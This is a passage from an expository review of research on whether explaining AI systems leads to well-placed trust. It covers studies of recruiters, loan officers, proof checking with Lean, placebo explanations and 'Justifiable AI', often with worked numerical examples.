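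In the other main example, a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests they paid less attention because the system seemed good. Experience helped recruiters with the weaker system but made those with the stronger system do worse, perhaps because experienced recruiters kept thinking for themselves when they should have followed the AI.

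These studies are old, and many of today's systems are far more accurate. Their findings are still relevant, since people may pay even less attention to a system that is nearly always right. But lapses of attention also matter less if the system makes few mistakes, so we can't tell from these two studies how well people would do with a system that was 99% accurate.

Telling people how accurate a system is may not solve the problem. In a 2019 experiment that Buijsman also describes, Yin and colleagues told some participants that a model was 95% accurate and others that it was 60% accurate. The first group agreed with the model 81% of the time and the second 75%. Such a small difference in reliance is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to base trust on a system's published record.

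Buijsman also argues that opaque systems make mistakes harder to correct. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, engineers could easily guess why, but many mistakes are subtler. Someone refused a loan may agree that the lender has all the right facts but think it has drawn the wrong conclusion from them, and they will struggle to challenge reasoning that nobody can describe. If its mistakes go uncorrected, an opaque system that starts out more accurate than a transparent one may make worse decisions over several years.

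A reliabilist can accept all this and test people and AI together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes something similar. It treats complementarity, where people and AI do better together than either does alone, as an indicator of reliability. By this standard, the recruiters with the more accurate system were part of a less reliable process. Their employer could learn this from the results, without understanding the system, and change how the recruiters used it.

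Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these problems, outcomes give us no reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain. The outcome argument therefore changes what researchers need to measure, but it does not show that justified trust requires understanding. Buijsman also gives reasons for explanation that do not depend on outcomes, such as people's control over their own lives, and acknowledges that the usual kinds of explanation have done little in experiments to improve people's use of AI.

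### Explaining the decision instead of the AI

Buijsman proposes that people should be able to explain the final decision, even if they can't explain the AI that helped them reach it. This rules out some common arrangements, such as having a doctor approve or reject a diagnosis recommended by an AI, because a doctor who approves it may have no reason to give except that the AI recommended it.

It is better to use the AI before the diagnosis stage. One system for sepsis suggests possible explanations of a patient's condition and further tests that would help decide between them. The doctor then makes a diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, and patients had further tests if either found something suspicious. Doctors based the diagnosis on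 those tests.

A health insurance company has used AI in a way that would also suit a lender. The AI scores each claim, and the company automatically pays those that score high enough. An employee examines the rest as complicated cases, without help from the AI. The company rejects a claim only if a person has considered it and can give the reasons.

We can estimate the effect of this on the larger lender described earlier, whose network judged 930 of 1,000 applicants correctly. The network approved 760 of the 800 people who would repay and 30 of the 200 who would not. Suppose the lender now sends the 210 applications the network refused to a loan officer, who does not see the scores. Forty of these applicants would repay and 170 would not. If the officer is right about 80% of each group, she approves 32 of the 40 and refuses 136 of the 170. The lender is then right about 760 + 32 + 136 =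 928 applicants.

This is almost as accurate as the network alone, and the officer can explain all 144 refusals. The drawback is that the lender gains 34 borrowers who will default along with 32 good ones. If the officer is right only 70% of the time, the total falls to 907. The arrangement also depends on the officer's independence. She knows that she sees only applications the network has not approved, and she may start to refuse nearly everyone for that reason.

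Buijsman thinks the automatic approvals need no explanation, because nobody will want to contest them, and that reliability is enough to justify them. That seems right for an insurance claim but is less clear for a loan, because someone who borrows more than they can repay may later have good reason to ask why the lender approved it.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics offers the clearest case of justified reliance without understanding. An AI system may write a proof that is too long or too unfamiliar for anyone to follow quickly. Mathematicians can still find out whether it is correct if there is a version of it for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

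To use Lean, someone has to write the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. A small core program then checks each step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. If the program accepts the proof, mathematicians can rely on the theorem at once, though they may need months to understand why the argument works.

This differs from trusting a lender's network on the basis of its record. A record shows that the network is usually right, but the restaurant owner still doesn't know whether it is right about her. Lean checks the particular proof, so mathematicians don't need to know whether the AI that wrote it is reliable, let alone how it works. Even if an AI produced a thousand bad proofs and one good one, the good proof would be as sound as if a great mathematician had written it.

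Durán and Formanek borrowed the idea of surveyability, one of their main ideas, from mathematics. They call a justification surveyable if it is finite and someone can check it in a finite time, given their abilities. A formal proof may be far too long for a person to check line by line, but a computer can check it, and people can then rely on the computer with good reason.

People who trust a theorem without understanding its proof still need to understand at least what the theorem states. For example, a theorem about fluid flow might apply only when an outside force acts on the fluid.

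A checker can confirm the proof but can't detect whether a reader has a different theorem in mind. Someone who knows only that a computer has checked a proof about fluids might easily assume that the theorem also holds without an outside force. If the person translating a theorem into Lean gets a definition even slightly wrong, Lean may correctly verify a theorem other than the intended one. Mathematicians therefore have to read the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

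Mathematicians also need to understand the checker, or at least the grounds for relying on it. Lean's core is small enough for experts to inspect, so a mathematician who has never read the code can rely on people who have. Other people have written separate programs that can check the same proofs. Lean can also list the assumptions behind a proof, so readers can see whether someone has slipped in an extra one.

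Few decisions about people can be proved correct. A computer can prove that a network gave a loan applicant 41 points, but not that the applicant would have failed to repay.

### Does understanding replace trust?

O'Neill wrote that we don't need to trust where we have guarantees or proofs, and the example of Lean partly supports this. Once Lean has accepted a proof, nobody needs to trust the AI that wrote it. Mathematicians who have not followed the proof still need to trust Lean, but they need to trust it much less once they have worked through the argument themselves. Understanding therefore seems to replace trust more than it provides a basis for it.

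If understanding a system removes the need to trust it, it is hard to see how understanding could support trust. This puzzle arises mainly when the understanding is complete. A loan officer who could work out every decision for herself would not need to trust a network, or even to use one. But people usually understand only part of something and have to trust the rest. If the loan officer understands how testers evaluated the network, she has better grounds for relying on it in cases that she doesn't check.

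In *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (2023), Narayanan and Tan describe a different conflict, arguing that explanations and trust require incompatible attitudes. In their view, explanations are useful only to people who take a deliberative attitude and examine them carefully. Trust, on the account they adopt from Nguyen, involves an unquestioning attitude that puts doubts about reliability out of mind. A doctor who trusts a system for choosing prescriptions will therefore tend to stop examining its explanations, and one who keeps examining them does not fully trust it.

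Ferrario and Loi made a similar point about monitoring, but Narayanan and Tan focus more on what happens after explanations have created trust. A doctor may study an AI system's explanations closely during her first month of using it and find that they make sense. By the second year she hardly looks at them, so they no longer protect her patients from a new fault. Narayanan and Tan grant that explanations can still help investigators trace the fault after it has done harm.

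The two attitudes conflict if one person must hold both towards the same output at once. But people can deliberate about whether to trust something and then trust it for a while, as they do with a new colleague. The doctor could also examine one prescription in twenty, chosen at random, and accept the others without question. Narayanan and Tan themselves suggest giving the two tasks to different people. For example, a hospital's safety team might study the explanations so that doctors can use the system without constantly doubting it.

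### When explanation runs out of time

All of this assumes that people can get an explanation if they want one. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) use a mathematical model to argue that explanation can fail even when both parties are honest, rational and eager to succeed. In the model, explaining something means connecting it to something the listener already knows, and the explainer has limited time to find the connection.

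An engineer, for example, might want to explain to a doctor what a random forest is: a model that combines the answers of many decision trees. The doctor would understand it quickly if the engineer compared it to asking for several second opinions. But the engineer may not think of this comparison and may start with the mathematics, and the consultation may end before they find common ground.

The model represents an explainer's knowledge as a network of N concepts, including the one that needs explaining. The listener already knows K of the others, but neither party knows which. The explainer tries one concept at a time until they reach one that the listener knows. The expected number of attempts is

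N / (K + 1)

An explainer with 300 concepts who shares nine of them with the listener will need 30 attempts on average, while one with 3,000 concepts who shares the same nine will need 300. Truong and colleagues conclude that the knowledge that makes an expert or an AI system valuable can also make its decisions harder to explain.

It can be rational to give up early. If the two parties have no idea how many concepts they share and consider every number equally likely, their first attempt has a 1/2 chance of succeeding. Each failure should make them suspect that they share less than they had hoped, so the chance falls to 1/3 for the second attempt, 1/4 for the third, and so on. If a successful explanation is worth £100 and each attempt costs £12 of their time, a seventh attempt is worth making, because a 1/8 chance of £100 is worth £12.50. An eighth is not, because a 1/9 chance is worth only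 about £11. In the case with 300 concepts and nine in common, the first seven attempts will all fail about 81% of the time, so the two parties will usually, and reasonably, stop before finding an explanation that exists.

The parties in this model are less ideal than they sound, however, because the listener never tells the explainer what she knows. A real doctor could mention that she often asks for second opinions, or ask what a decision tree is, and a conversational AI system could use what she says to find common ground much faster. But Truong and colleagues point out that real knowledge is less well connected than in their model, which would make the search harder. The model shows that explanation can fail for lack of time, but not how often it does.

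If explanation fails, people have to either reject the output or trust it. Truong and colleagues compare such trust to trusting a calculator because it has always been right, and they recommend that developers build up independently verifiable records of reliability for particular kinds of task. London and the reliabilists want something similar. Trust can even have an advantage over explanation, because people who accept only what they can connect to their existing beliefs may never learn anything that doesn't fit those beliefs.

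Still, Truong and colleagues consider trust an inferior substitute for understanding. They worry that a language model's fluent but spurious explanations might win people's trust and lead them to demand fewer genuine ones later. Even well-placed trust leaves people with knowledge that they cannot adapt to new situations or pass on properly. A loan officer who trusts a reliable network can tell an applicant that it has refused the loan, but not whether paying off a credit card would change the decision.

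## Do people trust AI more, or more wisely, when they understand it?

On average, people report slightly more trust in an AI system when it comes with explanations. There is much less evidence that explanations help people tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, and in some experiments explanations made people worse at this. Researchers have seldom tested whether participants understood what they saw.

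### Three ways to measure trust

Researchers can ask people how much they trust a system, or count how often people follow its advice. They can also check whether people follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which comes closest to measuring well-placed trust.

Suppose an AI system advises loan officers to approve or refuse 100 applications, and its advice is right for 80 of them. An officer who always follows the advice makes 80 correct decisions. Another officer rejects the advice on 18 applications, 12 that the system got wrong and 6 that it got right. She makes 74 correct decisions by following the system and 12 by overruling it, for a total of 86. She relies on the system less than the first officer does and makes six more correct decisions.

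The officer with 86 correct decisions does well by choosing skillfully which advice to reject. An equally cautious officer who rejected the advice on 18 applications chosen at random would make only about 69 correct decisions, because most of the advice he rejected would be sound. The two officers follow the system equally often, so a researcher who measured only that could not tell them apart. Asking the officers how much they trust the system might reveal even less, since people can say they trust something and then ignore it.

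The benefit of overruling a system also depends on how accurate the system is. The skilled officer catches 60% of its errors and rejects 7.5% of its right answers. If she did the same with a system that was right 98 times out of 100, she would make about 92 correct decisions, six fewer than if she had always followed it. An explanation that makes people more critical could therefore improve their decisions when the system is mediocre but worsen them when it is excellent.

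### The average effect

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies, mainly of AI systems that do not generate text or images. It estimated an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), using a random-effects model, which allows the correlation to differ between studies. The square of 0.196 is about 0.04, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

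That is a noticeable difference between groups, even though it sounds negligible. If a bank gave explanations to half of its officers, a correlation of 0.196 would mean that their average trust was 0.4 standard deviations higher than the other half's. A randomly chosen officer with explanations would report more trust than a randomly chosen officer without them about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

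The average conceals large differences between the studies. Atf and Lewis calculated that about 78% of the variation was due to real differences between studies rather than chance. Their estimate of the spread of true correlations implies that the correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to nearly 0.4. A lender therefore can't assume that explanations will have the average effect on its own officers or applicants.

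Some of this variation probably arises because the studies measured different things. "Explainability" covered post-hoc methods such as LIME in 30 studies and models simple enough to interpret directly in 25. Sixty studies measured trust with questionnaires, while the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. Questionnaires record what people say about their trust, whereas observation may record whether they rely on the system. A correlation also doesn't establish cause, since people who already like a system may describe it as both clear and trustworthy.

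Even a perfect estimate of this correlation would not show whether the trust was deserved. A study in which explanations rightly lowered people's trust in a bad model would reduce the correlation. Atf and Lewis recommend that designers focus on making systems trustworthy, even if users do not trust them immediately.

### When more information reduced trust

One of the better-known early experiments took place in an online course where students graded one another's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh and lenient graders. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec randomly divided 103 students into three groups. The first saw little more than the final grade, the second also saw a short explanation of the adjustment, and the third saw the explanation, the original grades and the algorithm's changes to them.

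Among students whose grade was lower than they had expected, trust averaged 3.02 on a scale from 0 to 6 when they saw only the grade, 3.72 when they also saw the explanation, and 2.77 when they saw the original grades as well. Kizilcec concluded that designers should give people neither too little information nor too much.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. Each group had only 30 to 39 students before Kizilcec separated the disappointed from the satisfied. The explanation also included the claim that the algorithm corrected for bias, which may have reassured students. Satisfied students reported trust of 4.18, 3.70 and 3.89 in the three groups, which Kizilcec treats as no real change. But if the drop from 4.18 to 3.70 was more than chance, the explanation narrowed the trust gap between disappointed and satisfied students partly by lowering satisfied students' trust.

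Kizilcec varied how much students were told about their grading, but measured their understanding only by asking them to rate it. Those ratings were lower when students saw the original grades as well as the explanation than when they saw the explanation alone. Kizilcec also averaged this rating with the answers to three other questions to measure trust. A student who felt better informed would therefore count as more trusting even if their other answers stayed the same, so the experiment can't show whether understanding increased trust.

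### An experiment that separated openness from understanding

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested comprehension in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments with 3,800 people in all, participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two facts about the apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The two-fact and eight-fact versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all the apartments, so participants received the same advice, presented differently.

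In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those given a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment. They then saw the prediction and estimated the price themselves. The guess tests comprehension in much the same way as C(S, P), by measuring how well people can reproduce what the model does.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model made the best guesses. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model made the worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. Showing the weights therefore made the small model easier to understand and the larger one harder. A later experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. This is strong evidence that making a model more open doesn't always make it easier to understand, even when it has only eight weights.

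Understanding the model better did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the weights of the two-input model followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with hidden weights followed theirs. Both groups would have done better to follow their model more closely, since its predictions were more accurate than their own estimates. In the first experiment, people with the clear two-input model did report more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Asking only about confidence would therefore have shown an effect that did not appear in behaviour.

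Participants also priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. In both of these experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not. For a less peculiar apartment, with two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction.

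The third experiment changed the order of events. Its 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they knew anything about the model, and could revise their estimates afterwards. This let the researchers calculate how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the clear two-input model as to the hidden eight-input one. This time, those who saw the weights corrected the mistake about the three bathrooms as well as anyone else.

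Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment, and that estimating its price beforehand had made them look at it properly. They tested this on another 800 people by warning some that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, among people who weren't warned, those who saw the weights corrected the model less than those who didn't. People who were warned corrected it more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

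Despite these results, understanding a model can help people find its mistakes. The researchers designed the peculiar apartments after seeing from the weights that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, which let them predict where it would fail. Participants who saw the same weights earned a flat $2.50 for pricing a series of apartments, so they had much less reason to study them. An auditor with a week to examine a lender's model is more like the researchers, while a loan officer with a queue of applications is more like the participants.

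### Feeling that you understand

People can also feel that they understand a system after reading an explanation that contains no information. The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. For small requests, 60% of people agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies".

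Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried something similar in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people received no explanations, ten received real ones, and ten received empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details because they were necessary for the algorithm.

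| Number of people out of ten who | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Groups of ten are too small to support firm conclusions, and everyone in the study had a background in IT. The real explanations may have had some extra effect, since four people who received them strongly agreed that they had understood, compared with none of those who received empty ones. But the results cast doubt on experiments that compare an explanation only with no explanation, because some of the trust may come from receiving any explanation at all. Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers also include a group that receives empty explanations, as medical trials include a placebo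 group.

The effect does not appear everywhere. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to decide whether Eurovision songs had won or lost, with help from an AI system's predictions. Some people also received explanations that sounded plausible but did not reflect how the system made its predictions. They were less likely to follow the system than people who received no explanations, and participants tended to go with their own intuitions. The results may differ because the diet app's empty explanations contained nothing to disagree with, whereas people with opinions about pop songs can easily dispute a reason why one of them won.

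Explanations can also distort how accurate people think a system is. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people used an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to humans or did not. Those given explanations that made less sense significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had seen. Strange reasons can be a warning sign, as the word "Posting" was for the newsgroup classifier, but people would be equally suspicious of an accurate system that relied on real patterns they didn't recognise.

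### Good arguments for wrong answers

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) points out that in many experiments where explanations improved people's decisions, the AI was much better at the task than the people were. In one experiment, people working alone identified deceptive hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people using the AI with explanations 75%. When the gap is this large, anything that makes people follow the AI more will improve their results, so an empty explanation might help as much as a real one.

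They therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether each of 50 reviews of beers or books was positive or negative, with help from an AI that got about 84% of them right. Others answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that got about 65% right. One group in each task saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Other groups also saw explanations, which for the reviews were usually words that LIME identified as influential.

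People were more accurate with the AI's help, but explanations didn't improve their accuracy further. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. The difference between 89% and 88% was not significant, and the other two tasks gave the same result.

Explanations changed people's behaviour, but the effects on accuracy cancelled out. People who saw an explanation of the AI's answer tended to do better when the AI was right and, on beer reviews and logic questions, worse when it was wrong. In the example of the 100 loan applications, the skilled officer accepted 74 of the 80 right answers and rejected 12 of the 20 wrong ones. If an explanation made her accept 77 of the right answers but reject only 9 of the wrong ones, she would follow the system 88 times instead of 82. She might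 well say that she trusted it more, but she would still make 86 correct decisions.

Book reviews were an exception, where people did about five percentage points better on the AI's mistakes when they saw explanations. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to humans, so people learned to be wary of the AI. All the results about mistakes need some caution because the AI made so few. An AI that is right about 84% of 50 reviews gets only eight wrong, and on the law test it gave only seven wrong answers. Hundreds of people took part, but a few unusual reviews could have affected the outcome.

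The researchers tried to make people more critical by also presenting the case for a second answer. In one version, people saw both cases only when the AI's confidence was low. This made them agree with the AI less often on those items, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer to a logic question doesn't help much if you can't work out the right one.

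People still liked some of the explanations. On the law questions, 63% found the AI's assistance useful when experts had written the explanations and a case for a second answer appeared only when the AI was unsure. Only 45% found it useful when they saw just the AI's answer and confidence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. A company that relied on customer feedback would have concluded that the explanations worked.

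Of the three tasks, the law questions are closest to how people now use language models. In 2020, Bansal and colleagues could not find an automated method that gave reasonable explanations for these questions, so they condensed a textbook's explanations of the correct answers and wrote an argument for every wrong answer by hand. A language model can now write such an argument in seconds for whichever answer it gives. Today's models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, but when a model is wrong, its user will usually see a fluent argument for the wrong answer. The law experiment suggests that this makes the mistake harder to reject.

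### Newer studies of reported trust

*Trust Me, I'm Transparent* (Jantzen, Philipp and colleagues, 2025) examines how people respond to a general description of an AI system rather than an explanation of a single decision. The 335 online participants imagined using AI in higher- or lower-risk situations, some as operators of the system and others as end users.

The description increased perceived competence in all situations. Trust rose only among the operators, and people's willingness to accept the systems hardly changed. This fits the view that comprehensibility depends on the audience, and it counts against regulations that prescribe one description for everybody. But the study varied openness and measured perceptions, so it can't show whether the operators understood the systems better than the end users did, or whether their additional trust was deserved.

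Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin found a much larger effect on trust, according to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI. They told some participants how the AI worked, told others how it had reached its recommendation, and gave the rest no explanation.

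Confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional confidence in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Even if the answers had been as widely spread as a seven-point scale allows, the rise of 1.4 points would be a bigger effect than the average in Atf and Lewis's meta-analysis. It may be bigger because people who have just lost a case want to know why, as the disappointed students did in Kizilcec's experiment. People may also accept an explanation more easily when the defeat is imaginary.

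The explanations also reduced people's intention to appeal, from 5.26 to 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked and to 4.33 with an explanation of its recommendation. This is good if the ruling was right, because a pointless appeal wastes everyone's time and money. But if the AI had made a mistake, an appeal might be the only way to correct it, and an explanation that discouraged someone from appealing would have harmed them. The same applies if fewer applicants complain once a bank explains its refusals.

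The researchers found that people who received an explanation felt the court had treated them with more respect, and that this feeling accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This is a reason to doubt that trust depended mainly on comprehension. A court can show respect by explaining its decision even if the person understands little of the explanation, and an empty explanation might work almost as well. The study could have tested this by giving a fourth group empty explanations, of the kind that Eiband and colleagues proposed.

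### What the experiments changed and what they measured

| Study | What the researchers varied | Evidence of understanding | Could they tell whether reliance was well placed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilcec | Openness about how an algorithm adjusted grades | Students' own ratings | No |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Openness of the model and its number of inputs | How well people predicted the model's output | Yes |
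| Eiband and colleagues | Whether explanations had any content | Participants' own ratings | No |
| Bansal and colleagues | Type of explanation | None | Yes |
| Jantzen and colleagues | Openness about the system in general | Perceived competence only | No |
| Court study in ResponseSource | Whether people received an explanation, and of what | None | No |

Only Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues both tested people's understanding and knew whether the model was right. In their experiments, the people who understood the model best did not rely on it more wisely. But they tested only one simple model on one task, with participants who had little time, so their results are weak evidence that understanding never helps.

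A better experiment would vary understanding while keeping openness the same. Researchers could give two groups of loan officers the same published scorecard and explanations, but teach only one group how to use them to spot bad advice. They would test what the officers had learned, then have them judge applications with known answers, including enough errors in the advice to measure how many each officer caught. A third group, given empty explanations, would show how much of any change in trust came from simply being offered an explanation. If the trained officers caught more errors without rejecting more good advice, that would be direct evidence that understanding leads to well-placed trust.

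### What people ask to know

Most of these researchers decided in advance what to explain. Werz, Borowski and Isenhardt (2024), in *Explainability as a Means for Transparency?*, instead asked 26 people, half of them students, what they would want to know about three fictitious apps. One gave investment advice, one identified mushrooms and one chose music to suit the user's mood.

Participants wanted to know how the apps reached individual results. One said that people outside IT couldn't understand the code anyway, and asked which keywords or tone of voice had led to a choice of music. But for the investment and mushroom apps, where mistakes could have serious consequences, they asked even more about who had made the app and what data it used. They also wanted certificates or audits from independent institutions. They were mostly content to try the music app and see how it worked, although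 they worried about what would happen to recordings of their voices.

Atf and Lewis describe a similar finding from Vienna, where residents helped develop a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but it had little effect on whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted the tool largely because researchers had made it rather than a company seeking profit.

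It is sensible for people who can't judge an app's technology to ask who made it. When the mushroom app said "I don't recommend it", one participant wanted to know who "I" was. It might be a neighbour who had scanned a few pictures from an encyclopaedia, or the German Society for Mushroom Research. But people may say they care about an app's makers and then never look them up, and Werz and colleagues acknowledge that discussions can't reveal what people would actually do.

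## Should people understand how a system works or why its decision is right?

Someone who asks why a bank refused their loan may want to know what led the bank's model to refuse it, or whether the refusal was right. The two answers can be quite different. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, gives the example of a chess player who moves a piece because the board will look more balanced. The move happens to be the best one available. The wish for balance explains the move but doesn't justify it. The justification is the position the move leads to, which the player never considered.

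Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe a man who gives blood to find out whether he has a certain disease, expecting the blood service to test for it. This reason explains why he gave blood but is a poor justification for doing so, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

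A faithful explanation of a loan model's score names the inputs that led to it. A decision is justifiable if there are reasons that show it to be correct, however the model reached it. A lender could therefore publish everything about its model and still leave applicants unsure whether its refusals were right, or justify a refusal with good reasons that played no part in the model's decision.

### The case for justification

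The philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu argued in 2026 that justifiability serves every purpose of transparency at least as well as transparency does, so a justifiable system need not be transparent. A system is transparent, in their sense, if people can examine how it works, either directly or through a faithful post-hoc explanation. Their argument is about systems that advise a person, who then decides.

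They imagine a system called Justifiable AI, which consists of two models. One is a black box that makes recommendations. The other, which has learned from moral philosophy and whatever else is relevant, takes each recommendation and writes an argument that it is correct. The argument may have nothing to do with how the black box reached its recommendation. (Whether a language model's account of its own answer is faithful is a separate question.)

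The main example is Dave, who has late-stage cancer and only a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years but would probably spoil his enjoyment of food. Dave comes from a culture in which food matters a lot, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy it. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy. The black box recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group, which correlates with his preferences and his risk of side effects.

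A transparent system would show Susan that Dave's ethnicity affected the recommendation. She might reject the advice as prejudiced, and Dave would then get the wrong treatment. Justifiable AI would instead show her how chemotherapy would affect the meals that matter most to him. She had typed this information into his notes but overlooked it.

Muralidharan and Savulescu think the example is typical. Models mostly rely on proxies, facts that tend to go along with the facts that matter, and people can't tell whether a decision is right just by learning which proxies the model used. But the example depends on the proxy being right about Dave. Another patient from the same ethnic group might not care about food, and the black box might still steer him towards palliative care. If Susan knew that it relied on ethnicity, she would know to ask him.

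### Four purposes of transparency

People usually want transparency so that they can check that a procedure is fair, plan how to get a better result, challenge a decision, or trust the system. Muralidharan and Savulescu discuss each of these reasons in turn.

To test fairness, they imagine Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680. The bank refuses him a loan, and the system's argument is that his score is below 720. The bank refuses similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who sees one case at a time notices nothing wrong. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that an explanation of Sam's case alone wouldn't reveal the double standard either. Finding it requires comparing many decisions, and they propose auditing the arguments for consistency.

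On planning, they point out that if a network marks Sam down for being Black, he can't do anything with that information. He can try to keep a good credit score and a well-paid job, which a banker who reads the arguments critically will look for. This reply relies heavily on the banker, because if she accepts whatever the network recommends, Sam could meet every reasonable standard and still not get the loan.

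They think a challenge to a decision should be about whether it is correct. In their view, Dave has no complaint if palliative care really is best for him, whatever part his ethnicity played in the calculation.

They say that arguments for a system's decisions can make its users more reliable, though transparency doesn't make the system itself more reliable. Any argument for a wrong decision must contain a false statement or a flaw in its reasoning, which an expert may spot. An expert who can judge the advice can also take responsibility for following it. This can increase trust, just as we trust a mechanic who will refund a failed repair more than an equally skilled one who won't.

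But the flaw may be hard to spot if the argument merely leaves something out. Susan reviewed her own case for chemotherapy and found nothing wrong with it, because she still didn't notice that she had ignored Dave's love of food. If the black box had wrongly recommended chemotherapy, the other model could have written the same argument, and Susan would probably have agreed with it.

### When a reliable system disagrees with a persuasive one

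A system's arguments can matter even when another system is more reliable. Muralidharan and Savulescu consider system A, which is 99% reliable and gives no reasons, and system B, which is 80% reliable and argues for its answers. One objection is that only reliability matters, so we should side with A when the two systems disagree. The reply is that it depends on B's argument, because A is wrong 1% of the time and a good argument may show that this is one of those times.

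This is right in principle, but B's argument has to be very good. Suppose A and B answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. A is right and B wrong on 1,980 of them (0.99 × 0.20 × 10,000), and the reverse happens on 80 (0.01 × 0.80 × 10,000). So when they disagree, the odds favour A by about 25 to 1. If the systems tend to fail on the same questions, the odds favour A even more.

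Suppose a reader finds B's argument convincing in 90% of the disagreements where B is right and 10% of those where B is wrong. The reader is nine times as likely to be convinced when B is right, so being convinced is strong evidence for B by most standards. But the reader is convinced 72 times when B is right and 198 times when B is wrong, so even after finding B's argument convincing, the reader should think A has a 198/270 chance of being right, or about 73%.

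| How often B's argument convinces the reader when B is right | How often it does so when B is wrong | Chance that A is right, given a convincing argument |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 96% |
| 90% | 10% | 73% |
| 90% | 2% | 35% |
| 90% | Never | 0% |

Readers in the top row can't tell sound arguments from unsound ones, so the arguments don't change A's 96% chance of being right. The bottom row is the case Muralidharan and Savulescu have in mind, where B cites decisive evidence that the reader can confirm. In the rows between, siding with B whenever its argument is convincing introduces more mistakes than it corrects, unless B's argument is at least 25 times as likely to be convincing when B is right as when it is wrong. For example, the reader in the second row would correct 72 of A's mistakes but introduce 198 new ones.

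Reasons help much more when B is the only system available. B gets 8,000 of the 10,000 questions right. The reader who is convinced by 90% of good arguments and 10% of bad ones would accept 7,200 right answers and 200 wrong ones. About 97% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 80% of B's answers overall. The reader still needs another way to handle the remaining 2,600 questions.

Real readers may be much worse at this. In the law-test experiment by Bansal and colleagues, described earlier, people read arguments for the AI's answers, much as users of Justifiable AI would, and the arguments tended to make them do worse when the AI was wrong. Muralidharan and Savulescu accept that a persuasive rationalisation can mislead people, but they reply that a genuine justification has force whether or not people can recognise one, that designers can make a system both reliable and justifiable,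 and that people find flaws in someone else's argument more easily than in their own. The second reply is the strongest, since it means nobody has to choose B. But if A also wrote arguments, readers would still have to find the only 100 answers in 10,000 that they should overrule.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

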